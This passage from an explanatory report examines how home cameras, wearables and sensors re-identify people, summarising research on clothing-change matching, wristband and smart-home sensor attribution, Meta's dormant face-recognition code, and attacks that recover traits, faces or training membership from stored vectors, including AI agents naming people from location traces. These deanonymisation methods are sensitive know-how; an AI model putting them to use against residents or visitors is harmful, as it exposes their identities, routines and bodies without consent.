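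The simplest method compared each track with pictures of the residents from the start of the session. It was 63% accurate when the pictures showed each resident in one outfit, and 86% when they showed every outfit the residents would wear. A second method added a rule that two tracks visible at the same moment, on one camera or on two whose views don't overlap, must belong to different people. It then grouped tracks around its most confident matches. With one outfit per resident, this method was 83% accurate, recovering most of the accuracy the simplest method lost when residents changed clothes.

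These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers had removed boxes showing the wrong person from each track. In a harder version without pictures of the residents, they judged the results too poor for a practical system.

A link can last longer when the system has already stored a person's outfits. Ortho-ReID's results on LTCC also show the effect of known clothing, with 85.4% when the gallery includes some pictures of the person in the same clothes and 56.1% when it doesn't. People rewear their clothes, so if a system stores a gardener in overalls in May and a rain jacket in June, it already has a picture of the jacket to match against when the gardener wears it again in July. Keeping vectors for longer therefore preserves a person's history and also makes that person easier to recognise next time.

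In *Long-Term Identity-Aware Multi-Person Tracking for Surveillance Video Summarization*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2016) tracked people in Caremedia, a dataset recorded in a nursing home. Fifteen ceiling cameras filmed 49 people for seven hours and 45 minutes, producing 116 hours of video. The tracker compared the colours of people's clothes and used face recognition, which identified the person in about 71,000 of 403,000 detections. It located a person 57% of the time, and 65% of its identifications were right. The recording covers a single day, so it can't show whether the links would have lasted until the next day.

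Yu and colleagues used the tracks to generate a "visual diary" for each of three residents, meant to help doctors and staff assess their health. It listed when a resident changed rooms, sat down, stood up or spent time with somebody. Only 38% of the entries were correct, and the diary included 52% of the events that had happened. Entries about time spent with others were the least precise, at 29%, mainly because the software had to track both people correctly. Current software would do better, but a record of who met whom still depends on identifying both people correctly.

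### What a vendor promises

Plumerai puts out of scope recognising people the next day or after they have changed clothes, and telling apart people in near-identical clothing, such as school or company uniforms. These limits fit the CHIRLA results, in which accuracy is moderate within a session and drops sharply across days.

But the company says only that the product isn't designed to "reliably handle" substantial changes. It may still sometimes link the gardener correctly the following day, or link two pupils in the same uniform by mistake. "Out of scope" is a warning to the owner not to rely on such links, but it doesn't assure a visitor that they won't occur.

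### Why a home makes a weak signal strong

A false match occurs when the system takes two different people for the same person. If the chance of this in one comparison is *f*, the chance of avoiding it is 1 − *f*. With *N* people in the gallery and independent comparisons, the chance of avoiding it every time is (1 − *f*)ᴺ. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

| False-match rate per comparison | 5 people | 20 people | 1,000 people |
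|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 63% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | over 99.9% |

These rates are illustrations, not measurements of a product. They show why a description of someone's build and hair that would be nearly useless in a shopping centre can be quite informative in a house. For the same overall risk of a false match, a system with five people in its gallery can accept a false-match rate about 200 times higher than one with 1,000 people, so it can lower its threshold and recognise more people after they have changed clothes.

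The formula is limited because comparisons aren't really independent. A courier who resembles one stored courier in uniform will resemble the others too. Small risks also add up over many sightings. If a camera faces the pavement, 100 strangers pass each day, and the gallery holds five people, the system makes 500 comparisons a day. At a false-match rate of 0.1%, there is a 39% chance that at least one stranger is wrongly added to a stored person's history by the evening, and a 97% chance after a week.

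A home provides evidence besides appearance. *Separating Protocol Effects from Spatio-Temporal Evidence in Person Re-Identification Re-Ranking* (2026) cites the ambiguity of appearance across cameras as the reason for adding information about time and place. Such information is plentiful at home because few people live there, each has a usual bedroom, and the cleaner comes at a regular hour.

If a system has an exact list of who is in the house, it can also identify people by elimination. Once it has recognised three of the four residents, the remaining person must be the fourth. *Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification from Temporal Sequences with Transformer and Hungarian Optimization* (2026) reports 100% precision on two datasets with this kind of joint assignment, using the Hungarian algorithm. An unexpected guest would break the assumption that everyone present is on the list.

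A person's regular schedule can help identify them more than their appearance does. Suppose the gardener arrives in new clothes, and the resulting vector is only three times as likely if the person is the gardener as if it is someone else. If the gardener is one of 1,000 equally likely people in a street, the odds rise from 1 to 999 to 3 to 999, a probability of 0.3%. But in the back garden at ten on a Tuesday, the odds may already be 20 to 1 that the person is the gardener, and the same vector raises them to 60 to 1, a probability of 98%. An owner who reads "unknown person, back garden, Tuesday 10:04" will draw the same conclusion even if the software doesn't do this calculation.

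### Lasting tracking and mistaken identity

In the home, an unreliable link does little to protect people from being followed. If a system recognised a cleaner on only half of her weekly visits, a year's history would still contain 26 dated visits, enough to show her usual day, her hours and whether they are changing.

The same history that reveals her routine could also contain gaps and errors that lead to false accusations against her. If the system files the other 26 visits under a second ID, an employer who checks her hours may conclude that she missed half her shifts. If a colleague stands in for her one week, the regular time and place make the system more likely to record the colleague's late arrival as hers.

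Changing the threshold would reduce one of these errors only by increasing the other. The cleaner and her colleague are unlikely to see the record, so the people best placed to notice a mistake often cannot correct it.

### Who gets more of the errors

Some evidence suggests that errors are more common for some people than for others. In one example from the November study of CHIRLA, the AI judge treated long hair as a female trait, misjudged the candidates' gender, and moved the correct pictures down from ranks 2–4 to ranks 9–11. Dominguez-Dager and colleagues warn that the judge sometimes groups people by apparent gender, but they don't say how often. CHIRLA includes 17 men and five women, which is too few people to measure a difference in error rates between men and women with any confidence.

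The evidence on work and disability is indirect, but the mechanism is clear. Matching by appearance fails when people wear the same uniform, and at home the people in uniform are mostly couriers, carers and other workers, so the system is more likely to record them in each other's histories. Yu and colleagues' nursing-home study used a detector that could find only upright people, and it didn't track residents who were sitting or using wheelchairs. Layne and colleagues also list sitting and lying down among their main sources of error, because the methods of the time were designed for pedestrians. Newer detectors may have narrowed this gap, but anyone buying a care system has reason to ask for results on people who spend most of the day in a chair or in bed.

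## Can people be told apart by wearables and sensors that take no ordinary pictures?

Many people don't want a colour camera in their home, even for health monitoring, so some developers of care systems use silhouettes, wristbands or door sensors instead. Although people often call this data anonymous because it shows no faces, developers have found several ways to link it to individuals. They need that link when a system monitors a couple, because it has to record which of them fell or missed a meal.

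### Matching a moving figure to a wristband

*Who Goes There?*, by Masullo, Burghardt and colleagues at the University of Bristol, describes an early method for telling people apart at home. It is meant for patients such as those recovering from a hip or knee replacement, whose clinicians need to separate the patient's movements from those of the rest of the household. The system reduces each person on camera to a silhouette, a filled-in outline that is hard to tell from anyone else's. The patient also wears a wristband with an accelerometer, which measures how sharply the wrist speeds up or slows down in three directions. The system can tell which silhouette is the patient's because its arm moves at the same moments as the wristband, for example when the patient wipes a table, while a guest's silhouette moves at other times.

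One neural network turns about three seconds of silhouettes into a vector, and another does the same for three seconds of wristband data. Training pulls the two vectors together if they come from the same person at the same time. Masullo and colleagues first tried the triplet loss, with the video as the anchor, and ran into the weakness that re-ID engineers know from pictures: no single cut-off separated true matches from false ones. They replaced it with

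L = d(V, P)² + 1 / d(V, N)²

Here V is the video clip, P is the matching wristband signal, N is a wristband signal that doesn't match, and d is the distance between two vectors. Unlike the triplet loss, this loss never reaches 0. It keeps falling as true pairs move closer together and false pairs move farther apart, so one cut-off can work for many clips.

The score, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a true pair is closer together than a false one, so guessing would get 50%. The new loss raised the average from 58.0% to 76.3%. Some of the false pairs in that average combine a person's video with the same person's wristband signal from another moment, a mix-up that can't happen in live monitoring. When the false pairs combined two different people, the score was 82.9% if they were doing different things and 76.8% if they were doing the same thing. The people in the test hadn't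 appeared in the training data, so the system doesn't need to have seen a patient before.

The dataset covers only ten people, though, and the researchers filmed them one at a time. They then treated the separate recordings as simultaneous, so nobody blocked anyone else from view. The matching also fails when someone sits and reads, because the wristband signal is then almost flat whoever is wearing it.

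Each wristband belongs to a known patient, so matching a silhouette to a wristband links the silhouette to the patient's name. Masullo and colleagues intend this, and point out that the method identifies only people who wear a wristband. A guest stays unnamed, but if two figures are in the room and one matches the patient, the record also shows that the patient was with someone else.

Kano, Mori and colleagues (2025), in *CorVS+*, tested the same idea in a warehouse, where 29 workers carried phones on their lower backs and 19 ceiling cameras filmed an area of about 29 by 18 metres. These are ordinary colour cameras, but the software uses them only to trace where people walk. It compares the speed and turns of each path, over up to a minute, with data from the phones' motion sensors. Since it doesn't use appearance, identical uniforms don't affect the matching.

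Two people who are standing still look alike in both kinds of data, so the software also rates how informative each comparison is and ignores those that rate poorly. It gives a track a worker's ID only if exactly one phone has an average match probability above 90%. If every phone scores below 10%, it records the person as not carrying a phone. Otherwise it leaves the track undecided. The table shows the results of a half-hour test.

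| People tracked | Tracks | Correct | Given a wrong worker's ID | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with phones | 96 | 70 | 3 | 23 |
| People without phones | 146 | 63 | 15 | 68 |

CorVS+ had an F1 score of 76.1%, which combines how many of the assigned IDs were right with how many workers' tracks got the right ID. An earlier method that also uses deep learning scored 58.5%, and simply comparing when people walked and stopped scored 13.1%. Most errors came from short tracks. Weighted by time, 99.5% of what CorVS+ attributed to a worker was right, and it correctly labelled 97% of the time in the workers' tracks. A worker's history over a shift could therefore be nearly complete, while a truck driver who crosses the floor in 20 seconds might be recorded as an employee. The researchers corrected tracking errors by hand before the test, so a live system would probably do worse.

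Kano and colleagues' method stores no faces, but it still tracks the positions of known people, because each worker enters an ID on the phone before the recording starts. The researchers argue that it raises fewer privacy concerns than face recognition because it needs no database of profiles. However, they also propose using the position data to model how people work and cross-referencing it with the warehouse's logs. A care agency could do much the same with its carers' phones in a client's home, if the home had suitable cameras.

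### Working out who opened the fridge

Door, chair and motion sensors record even less. An entry may contain only a time, a sensor and a change, such as "19:06:13, fridge door, open". Chen, Cumin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Resident Data Association in Smart Homes via MDP Modeling and Behavior Cloning*, call such sensors privacy-preserving, but explain that data from a shared home is of limited use until someone works out who triggered each sensor. Earlier researchers used cooking times and night-time bathroom visits to predict declining health in older people, but had to discard all their data from two-person households.

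If someone lives alone, there is little need to tell people apart, because nearly every event in the sensor log is theirs. Leaving out pictures therefore does not make the log anonymous.

Chen and colleagues' software for shared homes keeps a list of recent events for each person it has detected. When a new event arrives, it estimates how likely each person is to have caused it, and it can also add a newcomer. If Alice sat down in the bedroom a second ago, she is unlikely to have just opened the fridge. The software learns such patterns from recordings in which people have labelled every event. One version is a small neural network, and the other is a language model that also receives the floor plan and sensor descriptions as text.

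They tested the software on three public datasets. In CASAS, pairs of people did 15 set activities in a home where most of the sensors were motion detectors on the ceiling. MARBLE has 76 short, scripted sessions with one to four people. MuRAL has 21 sessions in which two to four people acted freely and could come and go.

| Dataset | Sensors | Accuracy if one person gets every event | Accuracy of the trained software |
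|---|---|---|---|
| CASAS | 37 | 58.0% | 75.7% (small network) |
| MARBLE | 16 | 72.9% | 82.4% (language model) |
| MuRAL | 23 | 55.1% | 77.3% (language model) |

Scores are highest on MARBLE, but the improvement is smallest there, because many of its sessions involve only one person. On MuRAL, an earlier method that used GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model, scored 61.6%. The new language model has only 4 billion parameters, so this kind of tracking doesn't require access to the most powerful AI.

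These scores measure how well the software tells people apart over 16 consecutive events. It labels them A, B and C without having their names, which is in effect re-ID without a camera. Anyone who knows which bedroom is Alice's could soon work out which label is hers.

Later events can also change the record of earlier ones. In one CASAS session, the small network gave person A a probability of 0.865 of having triggered the first motion sensor, and person B 0.507. The probability that both had triggered it was 0.865 × 0.507 = 0.44, slightly higher than for A alone, 0.865 × (1 − 0.507) = 0.43. The software wrongly chose both when it had to decide at once. When the researchers let it keep several possible histories open, it concluded four events later that A alone had triggered the first sensor, because a distant sensor showed that B had only just appeared.

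A single mistake can also carry over into later events. In one MuRAL session, A put a bag on the sofa and went to the bathroom. The sofa sensor switched off late, one second before the bathroom sensor came on, so it looked as if A couldn't have got there in time. The language model attributed the bathroom visit to B and then kept the two residents swapped for most of the next eight minutes, so A's use of the stove also ended up in B's record. It labelled a third resident, who arrived later, correctly throughout. Errors add up over longer stretches. On MuRAL, the small network's accuracy fell from 90.8% over the shortest stretches to 45.7% over 128 events.

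Such swaps could mislead a doctor more than the average accuracy suggests. Chen and colleagues used the CASAS results to estimate how long each resident spent on each activity, assuming that the system recognised the activities perfectly. For the first five activities in a session, the estimated totals were within 7% of the true times. But in two of the eight test sessions, the software credited more than five minutes of one resident's activity around dinner preparation to the other.

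The software doesn't always need labelled recordings from the home it monitors. A language model trained on the MARBLE dataset scored 69.5% on the MuRAL dataset after researchers changed only the description of the house and residents. When trained on MuRAL and tested on MARBLE, the model assigned almost everything to one person.

All three datasets come from controlled set-ups with more sensors than most homes have, and real sensors misfire. When the researchers added random events to CASAS at a rate of 10%, accuracy fell to 58.1%, about what one would get on the clean data by assigning every event to the same person. The software also recognised only 35% to 42% of the events that two people triggered together as shared. It mostly assigned the rest to one person, so it could easily miss that two people were together.

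### Radio signals and the way people walk

Radio sensing requires no camera or wearable device. People's bodies reflect and absorb radio waves, so someone crossing a room changes the signal a Wi-Fi receiver gets from a router. Radar sends out its own signal and uses the echo to measure distance and speed, including the swing of arms and legs. A neural network can turn a few seconds of either signal into a vector and compare it with stored vectors, much as it does with pictures. Radio waves also pass through clothing and many interior walls, so closing a door doesn't necessarily stop the measurement.

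Such a system can pick up gait, a person's way of walking. Masullo and colleagues had to take care that their network didn't rely on personal ways of moving. If every false pair of video and wristband data in training had come from two different people, the network could have learned to recognise individuals instead of checking whether the two recordings were synchronised. A silhouette may therefore reveal more about a person's identity than it appears to.

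How well gait identifies people depends on what they are doing. Kano and colleagues note that gait recognition needs less image detail than face recognition, but say it is ineffective in industrial settings because the movements of the job hide how each person walks. Homes may pose a similar problem, since people carry laundry, shuffle in slippers or take only a few steps between rooms. Someone recovering from knee surgery might also walk differently from month to month. A test of people walking up and down a laboratory on one day would therefore be weak evidence of how well gait recognition works in a home hallway over a year.

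A system can also use Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to locate a person's phone. This separate technique is easier to avoid, because a visitor can switch the phone off or leave it in the car but can't stop their body from disturbing a radio signal. Phone location is also prone to errors. Kano and colleagues explain that in warehouses, packages and human bodies disturb the signals, and maps of signal strength go out of date as goods move. Phone location might be easier in a home, where furniture moves less often.

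Different sensors can also contribute to one record. Software that combines radar with cameras, such as Intel's, could keep the ID a person was given by a hallway camera after they walk into a room that has only radar, as long as the positions match.

### What a wearable camera reveals about its wearer

Smart glasses and body-worn cameras do take ordinary pictures, but these show little of the wearer, who might therefore expect to be anonymous in their own video. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this expectation in *EgoPrivacy*, using 5,625 clips of people doing skilled activities and 4,000 clips of 112 people doing everyday things at home. Both sets pair the wearer's view with footage from external cameras. Earlier researchers had identified wearers by their hand gestures and by the way the picture moves with the head.

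In one test, the software takes a clip and searches for others by the same wearer. In another, it looks for the wearer in outside footage. The table shows how often the best model's top result was right, before and after training. The training data included none of the people in the test and none of the home videos.

| Search | Skilled activities, before training | Skilled activities, after | Home videos, after |
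|---|---|---|---|
| Other clips by the same wearer | 4.9% | 81% | 72% |
| The wearer in outside footage | 7.3% | 50% | 45% |

Chance accuracy for the skilled activities is 0.6%. These results contradict the abstract of *EgoPrivacy*, which lists identity among the things that models can recover with 70–80% accuracy without special training. An attacker would need suitable training data, but not data from the target.

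The models may succeed partly by recognising the surroundings. The best trained model recognised where a clip was filmed 89% of the time, and wearers recorded the home videos in their own homes, so a model could match two clips by the kitchen. This would still put the wearer's privacy at risk, because it would link their clips just as well as recognising their hands.

Li and colleagues also had models guess the wearer's gender, race and age group. Without special training, the best models were right 73% of the time on gender and 65% on race, whereas always naming the largest group would score 61% and 54%. On age they scored 80%, barely above the 79% from always naming the largest group. Many of the labels treated as correct came from crowd workers who judged the wearer's appearance in footage filmed from an outside viewpoint, so the models were partly guessing how a person looks to others.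 When the researchers examined which parts of the picture influenced the guesses, the wearer's hands stood out.

An attacker who also has outside footage can guess the wearer's attributes more accurately. The software searches that footage for likely matches, guesses the attributes of the people it finds, and combines these guesses with the one from the wearer's own video. For one model, this raised accuracy on race from 54% to 69%. The search can help even when it finds the wrong person, because the top match shared the wearer's perceived gender in 82% of cases and their perceived race in 83%.

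Finding a camera's wearer in outside footage is a form of re-ID that matches a first-person view to a view of the wearer's body. Li and colleagues give the example of a student who posts first-person videos online and also appears in the school's surveillance footage. If all the videos are on one account, one correct match could link them all to the student.

### Recognising the people in front of the glasses

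The people a wearer films usually show their faces, and some of the software needed to recognise them was on users' phones by early 2026. On 4 June 2026, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported that Meta AI, the companion app for Meta's Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses, contained an inactive face-recognition system known internally as NameTag. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times, and it had included core parts of the system since January.

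Horne (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, summarises how face recognition on the glasses would work. One AI model detects faces, a second crops them, and a third turns each face into a faceprint, a vector that the app can compare with faceprints stored on the phone. The system would alert the wearer if it recognised somebody. A version of the app from May called the feature "Connections" and invited people to "remember the people you met".

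NameTag was apparently designed to do more than remind people of forgotten names, since it also stored unrecognised faces on the phone, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). An app could use such stored faces to link a wearer's separate encounters with the same stranger.

Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy* quotes an earlier statement by Meta about face recognition in glasses: "Our competitors offer this type of face-recognition product; we do not". After the discovery, a spokesperson said that "nothing has shipped to consumers and no final decision has been made", and the company added that it was not building a central face database. Nobody could use the feature, so no working product had shipped, but the feature's components were already on customers' phones. The lack of a central database offers bystanders limited reassurance, because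 the system would compare faces with a gallery on each wearer's own phone.

The day after publishing its report, WIRED found that a new version of the app no longer contained the face-recognition libraries. Constantin reports that Meta denied the timing of the removal was related to the report. Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, described the feature as exploratory, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026).

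The code is good evidence that Meta had gone beyond discussing the idea, since it had distributed the models and written text for users. The code doesn't show how accurately NameTag would have recognised people, or that Meta had decided to launch it. But the glasses already have the camera and the matching would run on the phone, so Meta could presumably bring the feature back with an app update, and a bystander couldn't tell by looking at the glasses.

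## What can be learned from vectors, boxes and IDs when no pictures are kept?

A camera or robot can delete its video and keep only boxes, times, IDs and appearance vectors. This benefits someone it filmed in a dressing gown or during an argument, because nobody can watch the scene again. But people often also assume that the remaining numbers are harmless. *DiffMI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that face vectors have a reputation for preserving privacy. *ID2image* (Li, Smith and Huber, 2023) quotes Apple's advertising for Face ID, which promised that "It's impossible for anyone else to recreate your likeness from this", referring to the stored value.

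Suppose someone obtains the stored table of vectors, boxes and IDs but no pictures. This could be a hacker who gets into the cloud service or a former partner who still has the password. They can learn some things from the table alone, but for others they also need the network that computed the vectors, or one like it. That network may not be hard to find, because a camera that computes its own vectors has to contain it.

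### What times and places reveal

This invented log is for a house with one camera on the upstairs landing and another in the doorbell. Each row is one track. Position is the horizontal centre of the box, from 0 at the left edge of the picture to 1 at the right, and height is the box's height as a fraction of the picture's. The log contains no vectors, and neither the bedroom nor the bathroom has a camera.

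| Time | Camera | Position, start to end | Height, start to end | Person ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 22:51 | Landing | 0.50 to 0.92 | 0.60 to 0.60 | P-01 |
| Tue 01:34 | Landing | 0.92 to 0.07 | 0.60 to 0.60 | P-01 |
| Tue 01:39 | Landing | 0.07 to 0.92 | 0.60 to 0.60 | P-01 |
| Tue 03:52 | Landing | 0.92 to 0.07 | 0.60 to 0.60 | P-01 |
| Tue 04:01 | Landing | 0.07 to 0.92 | 0.60 to 0.60 | P-01 |
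| Tue 06:47 | Landing | 0.92 to 0.07 | 0.60 to 0.60 | P-01 |
| Tue 06:58 | Landing | 0.07 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.60 | P-01 |
| Tue 08:05 | Doorbell | 0.45 to 0.48 | 0.85 to 0.20 | P-01 |
| Tue 09:30 | Doorbell | 0.47 to 0.45 | 0.20 to 0.85 | P-07 |
| Tue 11:32 | Doorbell | 0.45 to 0.49 | 0.85 to 0.20 | P-07 |
| Tue 17:41 | Doorbell | 0.48 to 0.45 | 0.20 to 0.85 | P-01 |

P-01 spends hours at a time beyond the right edge of the landing picture and only minutes beyond the left edge, so the bedroom is almost certainly on the right and the bathroom on the left. A stranger can work out this part of the floor plan from the log alone. P-01 went to bed at about 22:51, got up at 06:47, and went to the bathroom twice in between, for five and nine minutes.

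The size of a bounding box at the front door can show whether someone is leaving or arriving, because the box shrinks as they walk away and grows as they approach. In this example, P-01 was out from 08:05 to 17:41, and P-07 came during that time and stayed for two hours. If P-01 lives alone, the house was empty for about seven and a half hours that day, and a burglar could check the records for the same gap in other weeks.

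A log kept over a longer period would reveal more. If P-07 comes every Tuesday morning, they are probably a cleaner, whereas a P-07 who arrives in the evening and leaves after breakfast is probably a partner. A gradual rise in night-time bathroom visits could indicate illness. Box shape also shows posture, since a standing person's box is tall and narrow and the box of someone lying on the floor is low and wide. This is useful for detecting falls, but it also records how a person spends the day.

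The log can't show whether P-01 was asleep or lying awake, and a wrong ID could attribute a resident's movements to a visitor. But deleting the vectors afterwards wouldn't change these rows. Deleting the IDs would hardly protect someone who lives alone either, since nearly all the indoor rows belong to that person.

### From a pattern of movement to a name

A label such as P-01 doesn't by itself name anyone. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) tested whether AI agents could put names to location records using only the open web. Their data imitated the phone location traces that data brokers sell and didn't come from home cameras.

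The 43 participants, all recruited in Switzerland, agreed to let the researchers use their home and work addresses. The researchers then simulated three weeks of location points around those addresses and added invented leisure stops. The agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, first looked for the places with the most points. Someone's home is probably where they spend nights and weekends, and their workplace is probably where they spend weekdays. The agents turned these locations into addresses and checked a federal register to see how many dwellings the home building had. They then searched directories, employers' websites and social media for a person who fitted both places, and stopped if the evidence was too weak.

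The agents correctly named 18 of the 43 people and gave one wrong name. The researchers had searched the web themselves and judged that public information was enough to identify 25 participants, so the agents named 72% of those judged identifiable. Each attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes without any human work. In a 2007 study that Thees and colleagues cite, a researcher using GPS traces and an online phone directory could name only about 5% of the drivers.

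The sample was small and not random, and 19 of the participants were listed in a public residential register. Real location data might be noisier than the simulated traces, though it would also contain real leisure stops that an agent could look up. No human analysts attempted the same task, so the study doesn't measure how much effort the agents save.

A home camera's log contains no map coordinates, so the 42% success rate doesn't apply. But a customer account may well include an address. The agent would then know the home, which is half of what it had to work out in the Swiss study. It could use P-01's working hours to choose among the people registered there. Visitors are harder to name this way because the log covers neither their home nor their usual workplace.

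### Reading traits from a vector

No single number in an appearance vector represents gender or weight, but a simple formula can combine the numbers into an estimate:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ + b))

Here v₁ to vₙ are the numbers in the vector, w₁ to wₙ are weights, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that, say, the person is a woman. This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method. To find the weights, someone needs vectors for which they already know the answer. They can then apply the formula to any other vector from the same network, including vectors a camera stored years earlier.

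Metz and colleagues did this with four body-recognition networks of different designs, which they had trained on 1.9 million images of 4,788 people. Each network produces a vector of 2,048 numbers. The researchers labelled people's gender by hand in three datasets, used half of the people to find the weights, and tested the formula on the other half. The formula could be used to predict gender from all four networks' vectors. In further tests, it could also be used to predict whether someone was walking towards the camera or across its view, and which of the three datasets a picture came from.

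Nobody had trained the networks to record any of this. The more accurate networks seemed to retain more information about gender and viewpoint than the less accurate ones, so better recognition doesn't necessarily remove other information. The result on datasets suggests that a vector carries traces of the camera or the setting. If a company removed the camera's name from each record, someone might still infer it from the vectors.

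Pal, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AttriBE*, compared how strongly vectors encode different traits. They estimated mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(V; A) = H(A) − H(A | V)

H(A) is the uncertainty about a trait A, such as gender, and H(A | V) is the uncertainty that remains once the vector V is known. The score is 0 if the vector provides no information about the trait. Across three re-ID networks and 2,077 people, body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, had the highest score. The vertical angle of view ranked second, followed by gender and then the direction the person was facing.

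In one of the networks, the score for BMI rose from about 0.6 in the early layers to more than 1.2 in the final vector. The score for facing direction peaked at about 0.75 halfway through and then fell to about 0.4. This makes sense because people turn around often but keep roughly the same build, so build is more useful for recognising them. It also suggests that networks designed to recognise people after a change of clothes may reveal more about their bodies, since these networks can rely less on clothing.

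Pal and colleagues repeated the test with a second dataset of 251 people, which included three kinds of infrared picture. Mutual information scores for BMI and vertical angle reached about 2.5, compared with 4 to 6 for identity. The results show that body shape remains in the vectors when colour is gone, although the infrared bands were not the near-infrared that home cameras typically use at night. The scores are not error rates, so they don't measure how closely an insurer with a stolen table could estimate someone's weight.

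Face vectors are meant only to establish who somebody is, but they can also record passing details, such as whether the person was smiling in the photo. Li, Smith and Huber trained small networks to detect such details from face vectors alone. With vectors from VGGFace2, a face-recognition network, the small networks were right about smiling 91% of the time, compared with 92% for an earlier method that used the photo and 50% for always giving the more common answer.

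### Turning a vector back into a picture

Websites protect passwords by storing a scrambled version, called a hash. When someone logs in, the site scrambles what they typed and checks whether the two hashes are identical. *ID2image* explains that this doesn't work for faces or bodies, because two pictures of the same person never give exactly the same vector, and the slightest difference would produce a completely different hash. The system has to compare the vectors themselves. Because similar pictures have similar vectors, an attacker can search for a picture that fits a stolen vector.

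There are two main ways to do so. One is to train a decoder, a network that runs in the opposite direction. The attacker puts many pictures of their own through the recognition network and trains the decoder to get from each vector back to its picture. The other is to use an image generator that can already draw realistic faces from random numbers, and to adjust those numbers until the face it draws has nearly the same vector as the stolen one. In symbols, the attacker looks for the input x that maximises

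cos(F(G(x)), z)

where G is the generator, F the recognition network and z the stolen vector.

Wang and colleagues used the second method. Their attacker has the vector and access to the recognition network, but no photo or name. They counted a rebuilt face as a success if other face-recognition networks, not used in the attack, also matched it to the right person. The attack succeeded 84% to 93% of the time against two systems designed to resist such attacks. They stopped each search early because pushing the similarity too high produced faces that matched on the attacked network but not on others.

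These results are for faces, and the evidence for bodies in Kansal and colleagues' study is weaker. They attached a small decoder to a re-ID network whose vectors have only 128 numbers, and the pictures it rebuilt showed people's clothing, apparent gender and build. But they trained the decoder and the network together, so the network could learn to keep what the decoder needed. Someone who stole vectors from an ordinary product, whose network wasn't trained this way, would probably get worse pictures.

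Kansal and colleagues also tested how well an ordinary re-ID network's vectors identify people, without rebuilding any pictures. They trained a classifier on labelled vectors of the people in the test, then used it to identify the same people from vectors of other pictures. It was right 72.7% of the time on Market-1501 and 90.1% of the time on CUHK03, another surveillance dataset. This attack needs labelled examples of each person, so it can't name a stranger. In a household, a former partner could label a few records from memory and use the classifier to identify people in the others.

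An image generator that rebuilds a picture from a vector fills in whatever the vector doesn't determine, so the result can look like a photograph even when details such as a scar or the colour of a jacket are wrong. Anyone who mistook it for recovered footage could accuse the wrong person.

### Joining two tables

Suppose the gardener works at two houses on the same day, and both have cameras that use the same re-ID network. Someone with both tables can compare their vectors as if they were a single gallery. The gardener wears the same overalls all day, so the match could be strong enough to link the two visits to one person. With tables from more houses, the attacker could reconstruct the gardener's round and list of clients. The cameras wouldn't have to be the same brand, because suppliers such as Plumerai license their software to different manufacturers.

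If the two cameras use different networks, their vectors aren't directly comparable. In the earlier example, the gardener's vector was A = (0.8, 0.6) and the courier's was B = (0, 1). A second network might produce the same vectors turned by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x).

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Gardener | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Courier | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

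Both networks distinguish the two people equally well, since the similarity between gardener and courier is 0.6 in each column. But the gardener's vectors from the two networks have a similarity of 0, while the courier's vector from the first network has a similarity of 0.8 with the gardener's vector from the second. Comparing vectors directly across the networks would therefore link the wrong people.

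This protects people less than it seems to. If the attacker knew a few people in both tables, they could work out the rotation and undo it for everyone else. Real networks differ in more complicated ways than a rotation, so converting between them would take more examples and be less exact.

For faces, an attacker may not need those examples. Wang and colleagues explain that developers once expected system-specific vectors to stop anyone from using one system's data in another. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *GMoE-FTI* that earlier inversion tools did depend on the network, and drew the wrong person when given vectors from an unfamiliar one. Shen and colleagues trained a converter for each of five common types of face vector. Another component estimates which types an unknown vector most resembles and blends the converters' outputs accordingly. On seven networks that the system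 hadn't trained on, face recognition accepted its rebuilt faces as the right person on average 40% more often than those from earlier methods.

The attacker needs one network of each type to train with, but not the specific network that made the stolen vectors. Someone with two incompatible tables could then rebuild the faces from both, run them all through a third network and compare the results. Shen and colleagues tested only faces, so using different networks may still make body vectors much harder to link.

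### Finding out whose pictures trained the network

Even if a company deletes its training pictures as well as its customers' video, the network can retain traces of the training pictures. In an attack called membership inference, an attacker uses these traces to work out whether a particular picture was in the training set. If the company trained the network on video from a nursing home, for example, confirming that someone's picture was included would reveal that they had lived, worked or visited there.

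Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) designed such an attack for re-ID in *Similarity Distribution based Membership Inference Attack on Person Re-identification*. A re-ID network separates different people better in its training pictures than in new ones, so in their tests, training pictures tended to lie farther from a set of reference pictures than new pictures did. The attack measures a picture's distance to each reference picture and uses a small neural network to predict from these distances whether the picture was used in training.

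The best version of the attack was right 81% to 92% of the time, depending on the re-ID network and the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. But half of the test pictures were from the training set, which is far more than an attacker could expect in practice. Suppose an attacker checks pictures of 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the training set, and the attack is right 87% of the time for both groups. It flags 87 people correctly and 1,287 wrongly, so only about 6% of those it flags were in the training set.

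Gao and colleagues also gave the attack 4,000 pictures to learn from, half of them known to be training pictures. The danger is greatest for someone an attacker already has reason to suspect was in the training data. Unlike the other attacks, membership inference exposes the people whose pictures trained the network, who may never have been near the camera that now uses it.

### Software that learned to match people without being shown any

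A camera maker could avoid re-ID networks and offer only a search for objects, such as a lost bag or a particular car. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether such a search could still find people. They used networks that search for objects by comparing vectors, and removed every person from the training data, which consisted of objects cut out of online videos.

The main test used CLIP, a popular network already trained on pictures and captions from the web. The table gives the mean average precision of searches for people. In the video clips, the pictures of each person come from one short video, so they are much easier to match than pictures from separate surveillance cameras.

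| Network | Video clips | CUHK03 | Market-1501 |
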